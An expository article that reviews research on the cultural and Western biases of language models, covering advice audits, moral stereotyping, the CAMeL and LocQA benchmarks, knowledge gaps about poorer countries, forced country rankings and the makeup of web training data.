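| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

*Averages worked out from the scores and anchors in Jeripity Venkata. Because of rounding, the gaps can differ by up to 0.02 from the published ones.*

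By these figures, India's gap is only the fifth largest. Advice for Indian users was the least individualist in the study, with an average almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale. This advice counts as too individualist only because India's anchor is lower, so the result depends heavily on whether the anchors are right.

The audit's survey questions probably don't match its topic. It identifies them by number, and in the World Values Survey questionnaire four of the five numbers belong to questions about something else.

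| Question | Subject according to the audit | What interviewers ask | Dilemmas it anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government | Unwanted degree, mistaken manager, dismissive doctor |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities | Wife's career |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good | Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives | Eldest child moving abroad, reporting a relative |
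| Q6 | Religion | How important religion is in life | Seeing a therapist, missing a religious event |

Judging by the anchors, the question numbers are probably not misprints. On Q71, China is at the collectivist end of the scale and Mexico and Brazil are at or near the individualist end. This pattern is easier to explain by trust in government than by deference to parents or doctors.

Another problem with the scale is that an anchor probably shows only where a country stands relative to others, in which case subtracting it from a judge's rating of a piece of advice would make little sense. According to the audit, 1 and 5 stand for the lowest and highest possible answers, but Japan's anchor of 5.00 for religion would then mean that every Japanese respondent called religion "not at all important". More likely, the calculation stretched the national averages so that the most extreme countries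 landed on 1 and 5.

The +0.76 is therefore not a reliable measure of how far the advice is from local values. The reversal for Japan is no more reliable. Jeripity Venkata attributes it partly to Japanese acceptance of divorce, but the question behind that anchor is about respect for authority. The finding that the models are individualist about marriage but deferential at work has the same problem, because the anchor for the workplace dilemma is trust in government.

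Some results do not depend on the anchors. DeepSeek-V3 also rated how strongly each reply promoted personal autonomy, and the three models averaged between 4.37 and 4.64 out of 5. These ratings are better evidence of an individualist lean, but the dilemmas encourage one. The woman says she doesn't want to give up her career, and the student already has another passion, so any reply that takes the user's side will look individualist.

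The advice also seems to adapt to the country, with average scores of 3.04 for India and 4.23 for the United States. But the judges' instructions named the user's country, which could have affected how they read the same words. The judges also did not agree closely (a correlation of 0.575), and no one from the ten countries checked their ratings.

The effect of language was small. When both the English and local-language prompts named the country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, and Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference. The local-language prompts came from Google Translate, so a change of tone in translation might explain shifts of this size.

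Even with the right survey questions, a national average would be a doubtful standard for good advice, as it was for the question about wife-beating. If a doctor has recommended a therapist for severe anxiety and the family calls this shameful, seeing the therapist is sound advice in both Lagos and Berlin. But the consequences of defying one's family differ between places, and an assistant that ignores this gives poor advice even when its conclusion is right. To test whether assistants take these differences into account, researchers would need people from each country to read the replies. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the audit did not measure what users in these countries want.

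### Predicting what other people value

The explanation for Japan is about a model's beliefs rather than its values. A model expresses a value when it says that divorce is justifiable, and a survey can show only who agrees. If it estimates how justifiable the average Nigerian considers divorce, it makes a factual claim that a survey of Nigerians can contradict. A model could have typically Swedish views on divorce and still predict Nigerian opinion accurately, as a Swedish sociologist might. When a user writes "I am from Nigeria" and asks for advice, the reply may combine a view of what is good with a guess about what Nigerians think.

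*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* tests such predictions. Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. The human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries, according to Dolan (2026) in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*. Participants rated statements about the same six moral concerns that Haslett and colleagues asked about, including care and purity, and the researchers weighted the answers to match each country's age and sex distribution. They then had several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, estimate how the average person in each country would answer. They requested each estimate ten times, which gave 103,680 responses, and ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

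The overall error for a country is the Euclidean distance between the estimates and the survey:

d = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₆ − h₆)²]

Here m is the model's estimate for one of the six moral concerns and h is the average human answer. The distance d measures how far the model's estimates are from the human averages, but not whether they are too high or too low. For example, d is √(6 × 0.25), or about 1.22, if a model is half a point too low on all six concerns, and it is the same if the model is half a point too high on three and half a point too low on the other three.

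The distances were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated the moral concerns of people in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated those of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care and authority in Western countries, and they underestimated equality and purity in most countries, especially less Western ones. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), Zewail said that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models.

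Testing in English does not explain the pattern. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, using local languages for both the people and the models, and the models' estimates for non-Western populations were still too low. A different questionnaire, with data from 63 countries, produced the same pattern.

It's less clear that the models favor Westerners. Suppose that Nigerians rate most moral concerns at 4.5 and Americans rate them at 3.5, and that a model estimates 4 for both. It has overestimated the Americans and underestimated the Nigerians just by making them too alike. Eriksson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and other recent models do understate differences between societies, at least for everyday norms. Countries also differ in how readily people choose the top of a scale, so part of the error may reflect how people answer questionnaires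 rather than their morals. Whatever the cause, the estimates are wrong and would mislead a company or ministry that used them in place of a survey. The human sample may not represent each country well either, since people who take online surveys may be more educated and more internationally connected than their compatriots.

The errors also depend on the subject. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, found that models' judgments on personal and bioethical questions cluster around values typical of WEIRD countries. The models judged offenses against civic norms strictly, almost regardless of the country.

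### Names and food in Arabic and Asian languages

A model's assumptions can also appear in the details it fills in. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) found that models completing Arabic sentences would suggest an alcoholic drink even when the sentence mentioned Islamic prayer. To measure this, they built CAMeL, a set of 628 Arabic prompts from social media and 20,368 names, dishes, drinks, places and other items associated with Arab or Western culture. In 250 of the prompts, only an Arab item fits. In one of these, a cook boasts of Arab cooking skills and then names the day's dish, which the researchers left blank.

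For each prompt, the researchers paired every Arab item with every Western item of the same type and compared the probabilities the model gave the two. The Cultural Bias Score is the percentage of pairs in which the Western item was more probable. For example, two Arab dishes and three Western ones make six pairs, and if the Western dish is more probable in three of them, the score is 50 percent. On prompts that call for an Arab item, a good model should score close to 0.

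The 16 models scored between about 40 and 65 percent. A score of 50 percent means no preference, and some models scored below that, though studies often cite the result as a preference for Western items. More importantly, the models hardly reacted to the Arab context. They scored about the same on neutral prompts, such as one about the worst thing the writer has ever eaten. Models trained only on Arabic text also had high scores, though mostly lower than those of multilingual models. Putting a label meaning "Arab" before the prompt made little difference, while adding a few Arab examples lowered the score for most models.

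CAMeL also tested models by having them write stories about characters with Arab or Western names. The stories more often described characters with Arab names as "poor" and those with Western names as "wealthy". Many of the stories about characters with Arab names opened with a birth into a poor and modest family. Here the models responded to the Arab names with a stereotype, which is a different failing from leaving Arab culture out.

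Newer models do somewhat better on a similar test. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to nine Asian languages, including Korean, Urdu and Hindi, with 19,530 items. It tested Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Aya Expanse 32B and Gemma 3 27B. In one Korean prompt, the writer says they absolutely have to try something when visiting Korea. On prompts like this, the models still found the Western item more probable than the Asian one in 30 to 40 percent of cases. These lower figures do not prove progress, because the languages and models differ from those in CAMeL. *Camellia* also found that model families differ in which cultures they associate with positive or negative feelings.

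These scores count every pair equally, including pairs of obscure dishes that a model would almost never mention. Users see only the few most probable words, so a model that scores 35 percent might still suggest a Korean dish nearly every time. Stories are closer to what users see. *Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) describes a study by Bhagat and colleagues in which 108 annotators from across India checked 540 model-written stories about Indian cultural identities and found at least one misrepresentation in 88 percent of them. The models answered about 77 percent of factual questions on the same material correctly in English, so much of the problem, as with GPT-4o and the Japanese pumpkin, was that they did not use information they could give when asked directly.

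### Writing suggestions and the people who accept them

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested how AI suggestions affect the people who use them, which the studies above do not show. The 60 Indian and 58 American participants had all lived their whole lives in their own country. Each wrote four short texts in English about a favorite food, a favorite public figure, a favorite festival and, in an email to their boss, a request for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with the tab key.

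The instructions to GPT-4o did not mention a culture. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for a festival. The suggestions adapted once a participant had typed something Indian.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the texts using an OpenAI model that turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar content and style have similar lists. The average cosine similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Some increase was likely whatever the suggestions contained, because people who accept text from the same source will write more alike. Texts from the same country also became more similar to each other.

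When only the Indians had suggestions, their writing moved toward the Americans' unaided writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and when only the Americans had them, their writing moved toward the Indians' unaided writing by 0.12. Both effects are small. The Indians also took more of their text from the model (53 percent, against 42 percent for the Americans), which could explain some of the difference. But culturally neutral suggestions would be unlikely to bring Indians' writing closer to that of Americans who had never seen them.

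A second test measured how accurately a simple classifier could identify a writer's country. The classifier's accuracy fell from 90.6 percent without suggestions to 83.5 percent with them. For the leave emails alone, it fell from 82.9 to 60 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The emails contain few names of dishes or festivals, so the suggestions must have changed the style as well. Better grammar is an unlikely explanation, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

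Writing about Diwali without suggestions, one participant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with suggestions, described family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth", which could also describe Christmas. Texts about biryani also lost detail, with regional recipes and side dishes giving way to phrases like "rich flavors".

The study also reports that Americans benefited more from the suggestions, but this holds only for the speed gained per accepted suggestion, and Indians accepted more suggestions. Overall, Indians finished 35 percent faster with suggestions and Americans 30 percent faster, a difference that was not statistically significant.

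There is little evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Three Indians named sushi as their favorite food, and all three had suggestions. The share writing about Christmas was almost the same without suggestions (3 of 24) as with them (5 of 36). Indian public figures appeared in 13 of 24 texts without suggestions and 16 of 36 with them, a drop that could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

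## How models treat places: the country they assume, the facts they recall and the rankings they give

GPT-4o suggested pizza and Christmas to Indian writers, and nobody could call either suggestion false. Models' assumptions about places are often easier to check, because facts such as emergency numbers and unemployment rates are on record. Researchers have tested these assumptions by asking questions that don't name a country, and by asking the same question about every country in turn. They have also asked models to rate places on qualities that nobody has measured, such as how moral the residents are.

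### Questions that leave the country out

The Spanish question about the emergency number comes from LocQA, a test by Mor-Lan and colleagues. It has 44 questions that don't name a country, such as what shape a stop sign is and who the first minister of defense was. Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and answered them for each country with at least a million native speakers of the language, producing 2,156 answers across 49 locales. Hindi, Hebrew, Italian and Japanese have only one locale each. The translators had to avoid hinting at a country, so the Hebrew version uses a general word for "parliament" instead of "Knesset".

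The 32 models included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. For the main results, they received each question with no other instructions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged which reference answers each reply offered as correct. An answer counted even if it was one of several in a list, but not if the reply mentioned it only for contrast ("unlike in the US"). The model's judgments matched those of human raters on 92 percent of a sample of 80 replies.

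The US bias for a language is the difference between two shares:

B_US = P_obs(US answer) − P_exp(US answer)

P_obs is the share of questions on which the model's reply includes the American answer. P_exp is the share of correct local answers, across all questions and locales for the language, that are identical to the American one. A model that answered each question for a locale picked at random would give the American answer this often. Without subtracting P_exp, a model would seem biased whenever a correct local answer matched the American one. The overall score is the average over the 11 languages other than English, each with equal weight.

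The regional bias measures which locale a model favors among those that share a language:

B_R(c) = [N_model(c) / Σ N_model] ÷ [N_data(c) / Σ N_data]

N_model(c) is the number of questions on which the reply includes the correct answer for locale c. To get N_data(c), we count for each question how many locales have the same answer as c, including c itself, and add up the counts. Both sums run over all the locales of the language. The second fraction is again what a model would get by picking locales at random, so the model favors the locale if the result is above 1 and neglects it if the result is below 1.

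Suppose that Spain and Mexico were the only Spanish-speaking countries and that the test had four questions. The replies in this example are invented.

| Question | Spain | Mexico | United States | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency number | 112 | 911 | 911 | 911 |
| Drinking age | 18 | 18 | 21 | 18 or 21, depending on the country |
| Days of the weekend | Saturday, Sunday | Saturday, Sunday | Saturday, Sunday | Saturday and Sunday |
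| Currency | Euro | Peso | Dollar | Peso |

Three of the four replies include the American answer, so P_obs is 0.75. That answer is also correct for one of the two countries on the first question, neither on the second, both on the third and neither on the fourth. P_exp is therefore (0.5 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 0.375, and the US bias is 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375.

For the regional bias, the replies match Mexico on four questions and Spain on two, so Mexico has 4/6 of the matches, or 0.67. N_data is 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6 for both countries, so each should get half. Mexico's regional bias is 0.67 / 0.5, or 1.33, and Spain's is 0.33 / 0.5, or 0.67.

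### What a US bias of 0.24 consists of

On average, the models included the American answer in 50 percent of their replies, compared with an expected 26 percent, so the average US bias was 0.24. The bias ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3, a small open model, to 0.42 for Grok 4.

In the most common form of this bias, which Mor-Lan and colleagues call intrusion, the reply gives the right local answer but needlessly adds the American one. Asked in Korean about "my international phone code", for example, a model listed South Korea's +82, but also +1 for the United States and Canada and +81 for Japan. Intrusion occurred in 17.5 percent of replies. Another 8.7 percent showed selection, in which the model chose an answer that is valid in only some of the places where the language is spoken and is also the American one, like 911 in Spanish. Only 6.5 percent showed erasure, in which an American answer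 replaced the local one, as with the French question about the constitution. Selection may do much more harm than an extra phone code in a list if it leads someone in Madrid to dial 911 in an emergency.

A thorough reply can also raise the score, because any mention of the American answer counts. The United States is one of the 20 Spanish-speaking locales, so a model that listed the correct answer for all 20 would get a high US bias score in Spanish even though it treated all the countries alike. Models that gave fewer definite answers, by contrast, tended to have lower scores. The judge found no reference answer in 18.2 percent of replies, with a range from 5 to 51 percent across models. The ranking of the models stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.81) when the researchers left these replies out, so a lack of definite answers does not explain most of the differences between models.

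The bias was largest for questions about the state and the country, such as currencies and constitutions (0.30), and smallest for law (0.05). But there were only three law questions, about jaywalking, paid vacation and pepper spray.

In a further test, the prompt named the locale, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" The more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes involved the American answer. Such models can still give the wrong American answer in a smaller share of all their replies. For example, if a model is wrong 30 percent of the time and a fifth of its errors are American answers, those errors make up 6 percent of its replies. If a more accurate model is wrong 5 percent of the time and two fifths of its errors are American answers, the figure is 2 percent.

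### Countries that share a language

In French, the models favored France and neglected Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In Spanish, they favored the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In English, they favored the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia. An Australian who asks in English when the school year starts may well get an American or British answer.

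Mor-Lan and colleagues attribute much of this to population. A locale's regional bias rises by about 0.19 with each tenfold increase in its number of speakers, which accounts for 41 percent of the variation between locales. But the models neglect the Congo even though it has one of the world's largest French-speaking populations.

A test of regional vocabulary also suggests that a country's size is not enough to ensure that models know it well. In *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026), ten models answered yes-or-no questions about regional expressions, and eight of them did best on those from Spain. Mexico has more than twice as many people as Spain but came third on average, behind Colombia. Chile, a fairly large and prosperous country, was near the bottom with Equatorial Guinea. Some of the differences reflect how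 willing a model is to answer yes. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero for 15 countries because it so rarely accepted an expression, so those scores are weak evidence of how well it knows each country's vocabulary.

### Base models and their tuned versions

To find out when the US bias arises, Mor-Lan and colleagues compared instruction-tuned open models, from families including Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, with their base versions. They first gave both versions three sample questions with short answers, such as what 2 + 2 is, so that the base models would also give answers. None of the samples related to any country.

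The tuned versions had a higher US bias than the untuned ones in every model family. Larger models also had a higher US bias than smaller ones, both before and after tuning. Regional bias was mostly lower in the tuned versions, which spread their answers more evenly over the countries that share a language.

Tuned models also give more answers per question, possibly because training for helpfulness rewards offering several options. The more a model's number of answers grew, the more its US bias grew (a correlation of 0.95). This is partly because of how the score works, since a longer list is more likely to include the American answer. But the added answers could have applied to any country, and the models repeatedly gave American ones. The comparison is good evidence that tuning makes models mention America more. It is much weaker evidence that tuned models are more likely to give a French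 or Korean user an American answer in place of the local one, because the score does not distinguish between replacing the local answer and adding an American one alongside it.

### Facts about rich and poor countries

A model might favor large Western countries because it knows more about them. In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) tested what models know about each country using World Bank statistics, which cover nearly every country in the same way. They chose 11 indicators, including population, unemployment, maternal mortality and carbon dioxide emissions per person, and asked 20 models from 2023 for each country's figure. Most of the models were small and open, but GPT-4 and Gemini were also tested. Each model received 2,225 questions.

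For a model's number a and the true number b, the error is

|a − b| / max(a, b)

If the true unemployment rate is 8 percent and the model answers 10, the error is 2/10, or 0.2. The error is 0 for an exact answer and approaches 1 when one number is many times the other.

| Group of countries | Average error |
|---|---|
| North America | 0.316 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.321 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.461 |
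| High income | 0.346 |
| Low income | 0.480 |

*Averages over 20 models and 11 indicators, from Moayeri and colleagues.*

The 15 countries with the smallest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the largest were all low-income, with errors almost three times as high. Eighteen of the 20 models had their largest errors on low-income countries.

Relative error can exaggerate the gap between income groups for some indicators. Emissions per person, for example, are tiny in the poorest countries. A model that answers 0.3 tonnes when the truth is 0.1 has an error of 0.67, while one that answers 8.2 when the truth is 8.0 has an error of 0.02, although both are off by 0.2 tonnes. Emissions had one of the widest gaps, but the income groups came in the same order for most other indicators, so the choice of measure cannot explain the whole result.

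When Cohere's Command model could search the internet before answering, its average error fell from 0.416 to 0.231, and the gap between its best and worst income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Replies that named a source were not necessarily accurate. The models mentioned the World Bank in 650 replies, although they were prompted to give only a number, and the average error in those replies was 0.465.

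### Newer tests of recall

The models in *WorldBench* are now three years old, and later tests give less uniform results. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that the gap persisted. It tested nine models, including GPT-4.1, on news events in 22 countries, using questions that DeepSeek-V3 wrote from articles cited in Wikipedia's pages on each year's events. For 12 countries, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States, and the largest gap was 41 points. Some models may have been at a disadvantage on the most recent events, which happened after their training ended, but nine countries were still at least 20 points behind when only events before 2023 were included.

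Models tended to be more accurate on those earlier events for countries with larger economies (a rank correlation of 0.73, which compares only the order of the countries). The correlation with the Human Development Index, a measure closer to living standards, was 0.55 for questions in English and 0.75 for questions in the local language. Every model did much worse in Amharic, spoken in Ethiopia, and Tok Pisin, spoken in Papua New Guinea, than in English, which adds to the disadvantage for people there. The figures for single countries are rough. For example, the test has only about 31 English questions about the Congo on events before 2023.

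Other tests found little or no advantage for rich countries. In *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025), a test of what models know about time in different places, Llama 3 70B did best on questions involving African countries, and the results showed no clear pattern by income. Few African countries change their clocks in summer, which may make such questions easier. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), Velvet-14B correctly answered 66 percent of everyday trivia questions about Africa and 59 percent of those about Europe. Each of these results is for a single model, and the questions were not matched for difficulty across continents. *WorldBench* avoids the problem of unequal difficulty by asking about the same statistics everywhere.

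*MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) covers 201 countries and territories with questions about distances, borders and directions. Eight of the nine models tested did better on high-income places than on low-income ones, but the largest difference was 5.8 points. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, because the models showed little knowledge of places at any income level. All nine scored below 23 percent, and always giving the most common answer to each type of question would have scored 28.8 percent. When the prompt included the necessary facts, scores rose and low-income places came last for every model, by up to 9 points. The supplied facts were longer for high-income places, which may have raised the scores for those places.

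Recent models still struggle to recall facts, even apart from geography. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on lists of facts, such as the stadiums that opened in California between 2017 and 2024. The best model without extended reasoning scored under 37 percent, and supplying the relevant Wikipedia page improved every model's score considerably. An assistant that searches before it answers may therefore treat countries more equally than the same model working from memory, if good pages exist for each country.

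Models also refuse to answer questions about some countries more often than others. According to *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026), most of the countries with the highest refusal rates are in Sub-Saharan Africa. Yet Angola, Madagascar and Laos were among the 20 countries for which the model it tested most often gave a factual answer. *WorldBench* left refusals out of its averages, so it measures only how wrong the models were when they gave a number. For someone looking up Chad's unemployment rate, a refusal with a pointer to the World Bank is more useful than a confident wrong figure.

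Models may also be less accurate about poorer countries because the answers for those countries are harder to estimate. In a study of everyday norms by Eriksson and colleagues, GPT-5 and three other models made smaller errors for more developed societies (correlations of −0.52 to −0.77 between error and development). But these societies also tended to have less unusual norms and larger differences between what people accept and what they don't, both of which make a society's norms easier to estimate. When the researchers adjusted for these two traits, most of the link with development disappeared, and in some cases all of it did. Nobody appears to have made a similar adjustment for facts such as unemployment rates.

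### Rating the residents

When a question about a place has no correct answer, a model's reply can reveal a stereotype. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) selected 2,000 inhabited locations around the world. They gave a model each location's coordinates, address and a list of nearby places, and asked it to rate the location from 0.0 to 9.9 relative to the rest of the world.

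The researchers first checked whether the models' ratings were meaningful by using topics with known values. The ratings tracked the real values, with rank correlations of up to 0.85 for infant mortality and up to 0.89 for average temperature. The researchers then asked the models to rate the average likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic of each place's residents. They argue that a model should respond to these requests by giving every place the same rating, answering at random or refusing.

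The ratings instead tended to be higher in places with higher infant survival, which the researchers used as a stand-in for living conditions. The models rated residents of Africa, South Asia and parts of the Middle East lower than those of Europe and North America. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the correlation with infant survival reached 0.70 for ratings of intelligence and was 0.56 for attractiveness. The intelligence ratings are easier to defend, because the model may have treated intelligence as a question about schooling, which does vary with wealth.

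Both of these figures come from the model's probabilities, not from the ratings it wrote. A model about to write "5" may also give some probability to "4" and "6". Averaging the possible digits, weighted by probability, shows leanings too slight to change the written answer. For GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of intelligence, the correlation was 0.22 with the written ratings and 0.59 with the weighted averages. But the weighted averages differed so little between places that no user would have noticed.

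A correlation alone is therefore a poor measure of harm, and Manvi and colleagues combine it with two other quantities:

B = ρ × MAD × a²

Here ρ is the rank correlation with infant survival. MAD is the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the ratings from their mean. For ratings of 4, 5 and 6, it is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.67. The answer rate a is the share of prompts for which the model gave a rating, and squaring it gives the model extra credit for refusing.

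| Model and topic | ρ | MAD | a | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, morality | 0.63 | 1.23 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Gemini Pro, intelligence | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, intelligence | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, intelligence | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

*Written ratings, from Manvi and colleagues.*

Mixtral's ratings of intelligence followed infant survival almost as closely as Gemini Pro's. Mixtral's score is much lower, partly because it refused to answer a third of the time. If it had always answered and its ratings had kept the same pattern, its score would have been 0.65 × 0.65, or 0.42. Averaged over the five topics, scores ranged from 0.09 for Llama 2 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4 Turbo to 0.54 for Gemini Pro. The models were all trained on similar web text, so differences this large suggest that developers can influence such ratings.

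### Twenty million comparisons

A much larger study of the same kind, *The silicon gaze*, appeared in January 2026. Kerche, Zook and Graham sent 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, between March and May 2025. Each question compared two places, as in "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The instructions included "You have to pick one" and allowed only a place name as a reply. The 311 comparisons covered subjects from corruption to pizza. Some were between countries, and others between states, cities or neighborhoods in the United States, Britain and Brazil.

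A comparison of 197 countries pairs each country with the other 196 in both orders, which makes 38,612 questions. A country gains a point for each opponent it beats in both orders and loses a point for each opponent that beats it in both. If the order changes the result, neither country's score changes. Scores can therefore range from −196 to 196.

The model ranked high-income countries highest for "smarter" people and put most African countries in the lowest group, with Chad last. Within Brazil, it ranked São Paulo and the Federal District above the poorer northern states. When asked where people are more beautiful, it favored whiter or richer neighborhoods in New York, London and Rio de Janeiro. But Western countries did not lead every ranking. Iran came first for poetry and Costa Rica for "vibes", and Brazil and Nigeria both ranked high for music.

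Kerche and colleagues sort the causes into five types, which they say overlap.

| Type of bias | Proposed cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | More text exists about some places, especially in English | France first for bread, much of Africa near the bottom |
| Pattern | The model repeats words that often occur together | Rich countries ranked as "smarter" |
| Averaging | The model reduces many sources to one popular idea | Iran and its classical poets |
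| Trope | Familiar stereotypes recur | North Korea ranked as the stingiest country |
| Proxy | Something countable stands in for something vague | Venture capital for "entrepreneurial spirit" |

The typology is a useful list of possible explanations, but the study did not test them. Kerche and colleagues call their discussion interpretive and did not correlate the rankings with income or any other measure. The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) summarises the study less cautiously, with the claim that ChatGPT "systematically favours wealthier, Western regions". The types can also fit opposite results. A shortage of text can explain why one country ranks low for bread and why another ranks high for poetry, because a few famous names can dominate when there is little text. Telling the explanations apart would require predicting a country's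 rank from the training text before looking at the model's answer.

### Would users ever see these rankings?

The rankings in *The silicon gaze* come from ordering ChatGPT to pick one of two countries in a single word, which most people don't do. When Kerche and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the best country in the world on its normal website, it gave a long reply that named different countries for different criteria. The rankings might therefore exist only because the model had no other way to answer. Similarly, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities disappeared when Khan and colleagues offered it a neutral option.

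The method also hides how strong a preference is. Kerche and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1, which raises the ratio between the probabilities of two options to the tenth power. A model that leans toward Germany by 60 to 40 will then answer "Germany" about 98 percent of the time, and Germany gets the same point as it would if the lean were 99 to 1. A map of such scores can show large differences between countries when the underlying differences are small. The rankings were also not fully coherent, because the model sometimes preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C.

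The ratings that Manvi and colleagues collected are less open to this criticism, since a model could give every place a 5. The models' ratings of residents varied much less than their ratings of infant mortality or population density, but for most models they still correlated with living conditions.

A small test that didn't force the model to choose provides better evidence. Manvi and colleagues put five ordinary requests to GPT-3.5 on the ChatGPT website, ten times each. One came from a user who was willing to live anywhere and wanted warm, welcoming neighbors. The model replied with lists of countries, and those it named more often tended to have higher infant survival (a rank correlation of 0.56). The median country it mentioned had 3.15 infant deaths per 1,000 births, against 14 for the countries it never mentioned. Even its cautious reply about the best country in the world named only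 high-income countries, most of them Western. These users had asked about kindness or diligence rather than health care, although recommending safe, rich countries to someone who wants to move may be sensible.

The objection is therefore right about the form of the rankings but only partly right about their content. A user is unlikely to read that Chad has the least intelligent people in the world, especially since models sometimes refuse such comparisons. About 16 percent of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal, most often on subjects such as ugliness or stupidity. But the same leaning can affect which countries appear in a list of suggestions, where users won't notice that one is missing. Forced choices also occur in software. A company that uses a model to score possible office sites will probably request a number or a name and discard any explanation, so its customers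 will never see the caveats that ChatGPT adds.

Newer models also differ widely in how closely the value they place on people's time follows a country's average income. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026), income accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation between countries in the values that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 gave, but only 39 percent for GPT-5.4 mini and 26 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Whether following income is a bias depends on how the values are used. Economists often value time by wages when they estimate the cost of a traffic jam, but a relief agency that used the same values to set its priorities would help the poorest people last.

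## How training produces the Western lean

American, French and Chinese developers use similar methods and much of the same web text, so training is the obvious place to look for the cause of their models' shared lean. To show that one part of training is responsible, researchers have to change it, keep everything else the same and compare the resulting models. Few can afford to do this with a large model, so the controlled experiments use small ones. Most of the other evidence comes from comparing models before and after a whole stage of training, or just from observing that the training material is Western too.

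### The language and origin of web text

Many developers take much of their pretraining text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages and gives the copies away. Its November 2026 collection has 2.2 billion pages. In its statistics, Common Crawl sorts pages by the ending of their web address, such as .fr for France.

| Ending of the address | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com and .net | 68.2 | 45.0 |
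| European | 12.8 | 29.7 |
| Asian | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| South American | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| North American | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Oceanian | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| African | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| .org, .edu, .gov and .mil | 12.7 | 6.8 |
| Other | 0.7 | 3.0 |

*Percentage of pages, from Common Crawl. The 2026 column covers crawls up to March.*

European addresses account for almost 50 times as many pages as African ones, although Africa has about twice as many people. The North American figure is misleadingly low because most American sites use .com. Companies elsewhere use .com too, so a .com address doesn't show where a page comes from, but most .com pages are probably in English. In June 2026, English was the language of 67.5 percent of the .com sites whose language W3Techs (2026), a firm that surveys websites, could identify. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026)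 puts English at 49.5 percent across all sites in mid-August, compared with 6.0 percent for Spanish and 5.9 percent for German.

These figures describe the web rather than any model's training data. W3Techs counts a site with ten pages the same as one with a million. Developers also filter the text heavily and seldom publish the final mix. Not all English text is Western, since Nigerian and Indian newspapers also publish in English. The match between a Western-heavy web and Western-leaning models is a correlation, though a plausible mechanism connects the two.

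### From English text to answers in other languages

A model uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for every language. The English "constitution" and the French "constitution" occur among words with similar meanings, so training tends to give them similar internal representations. English text about constitutions can then affect the model's answers in French. If the training data contains thousands of English sentences that give the date of the American constitution and only a few French ones that give the date of Mali's, the American date may be the most probable answer to a question in French about when the constitution was adopted. Norms could spread the same way. English advice columns might teach a model that adults choose their own careers, and it could then give that advice in Hindi.

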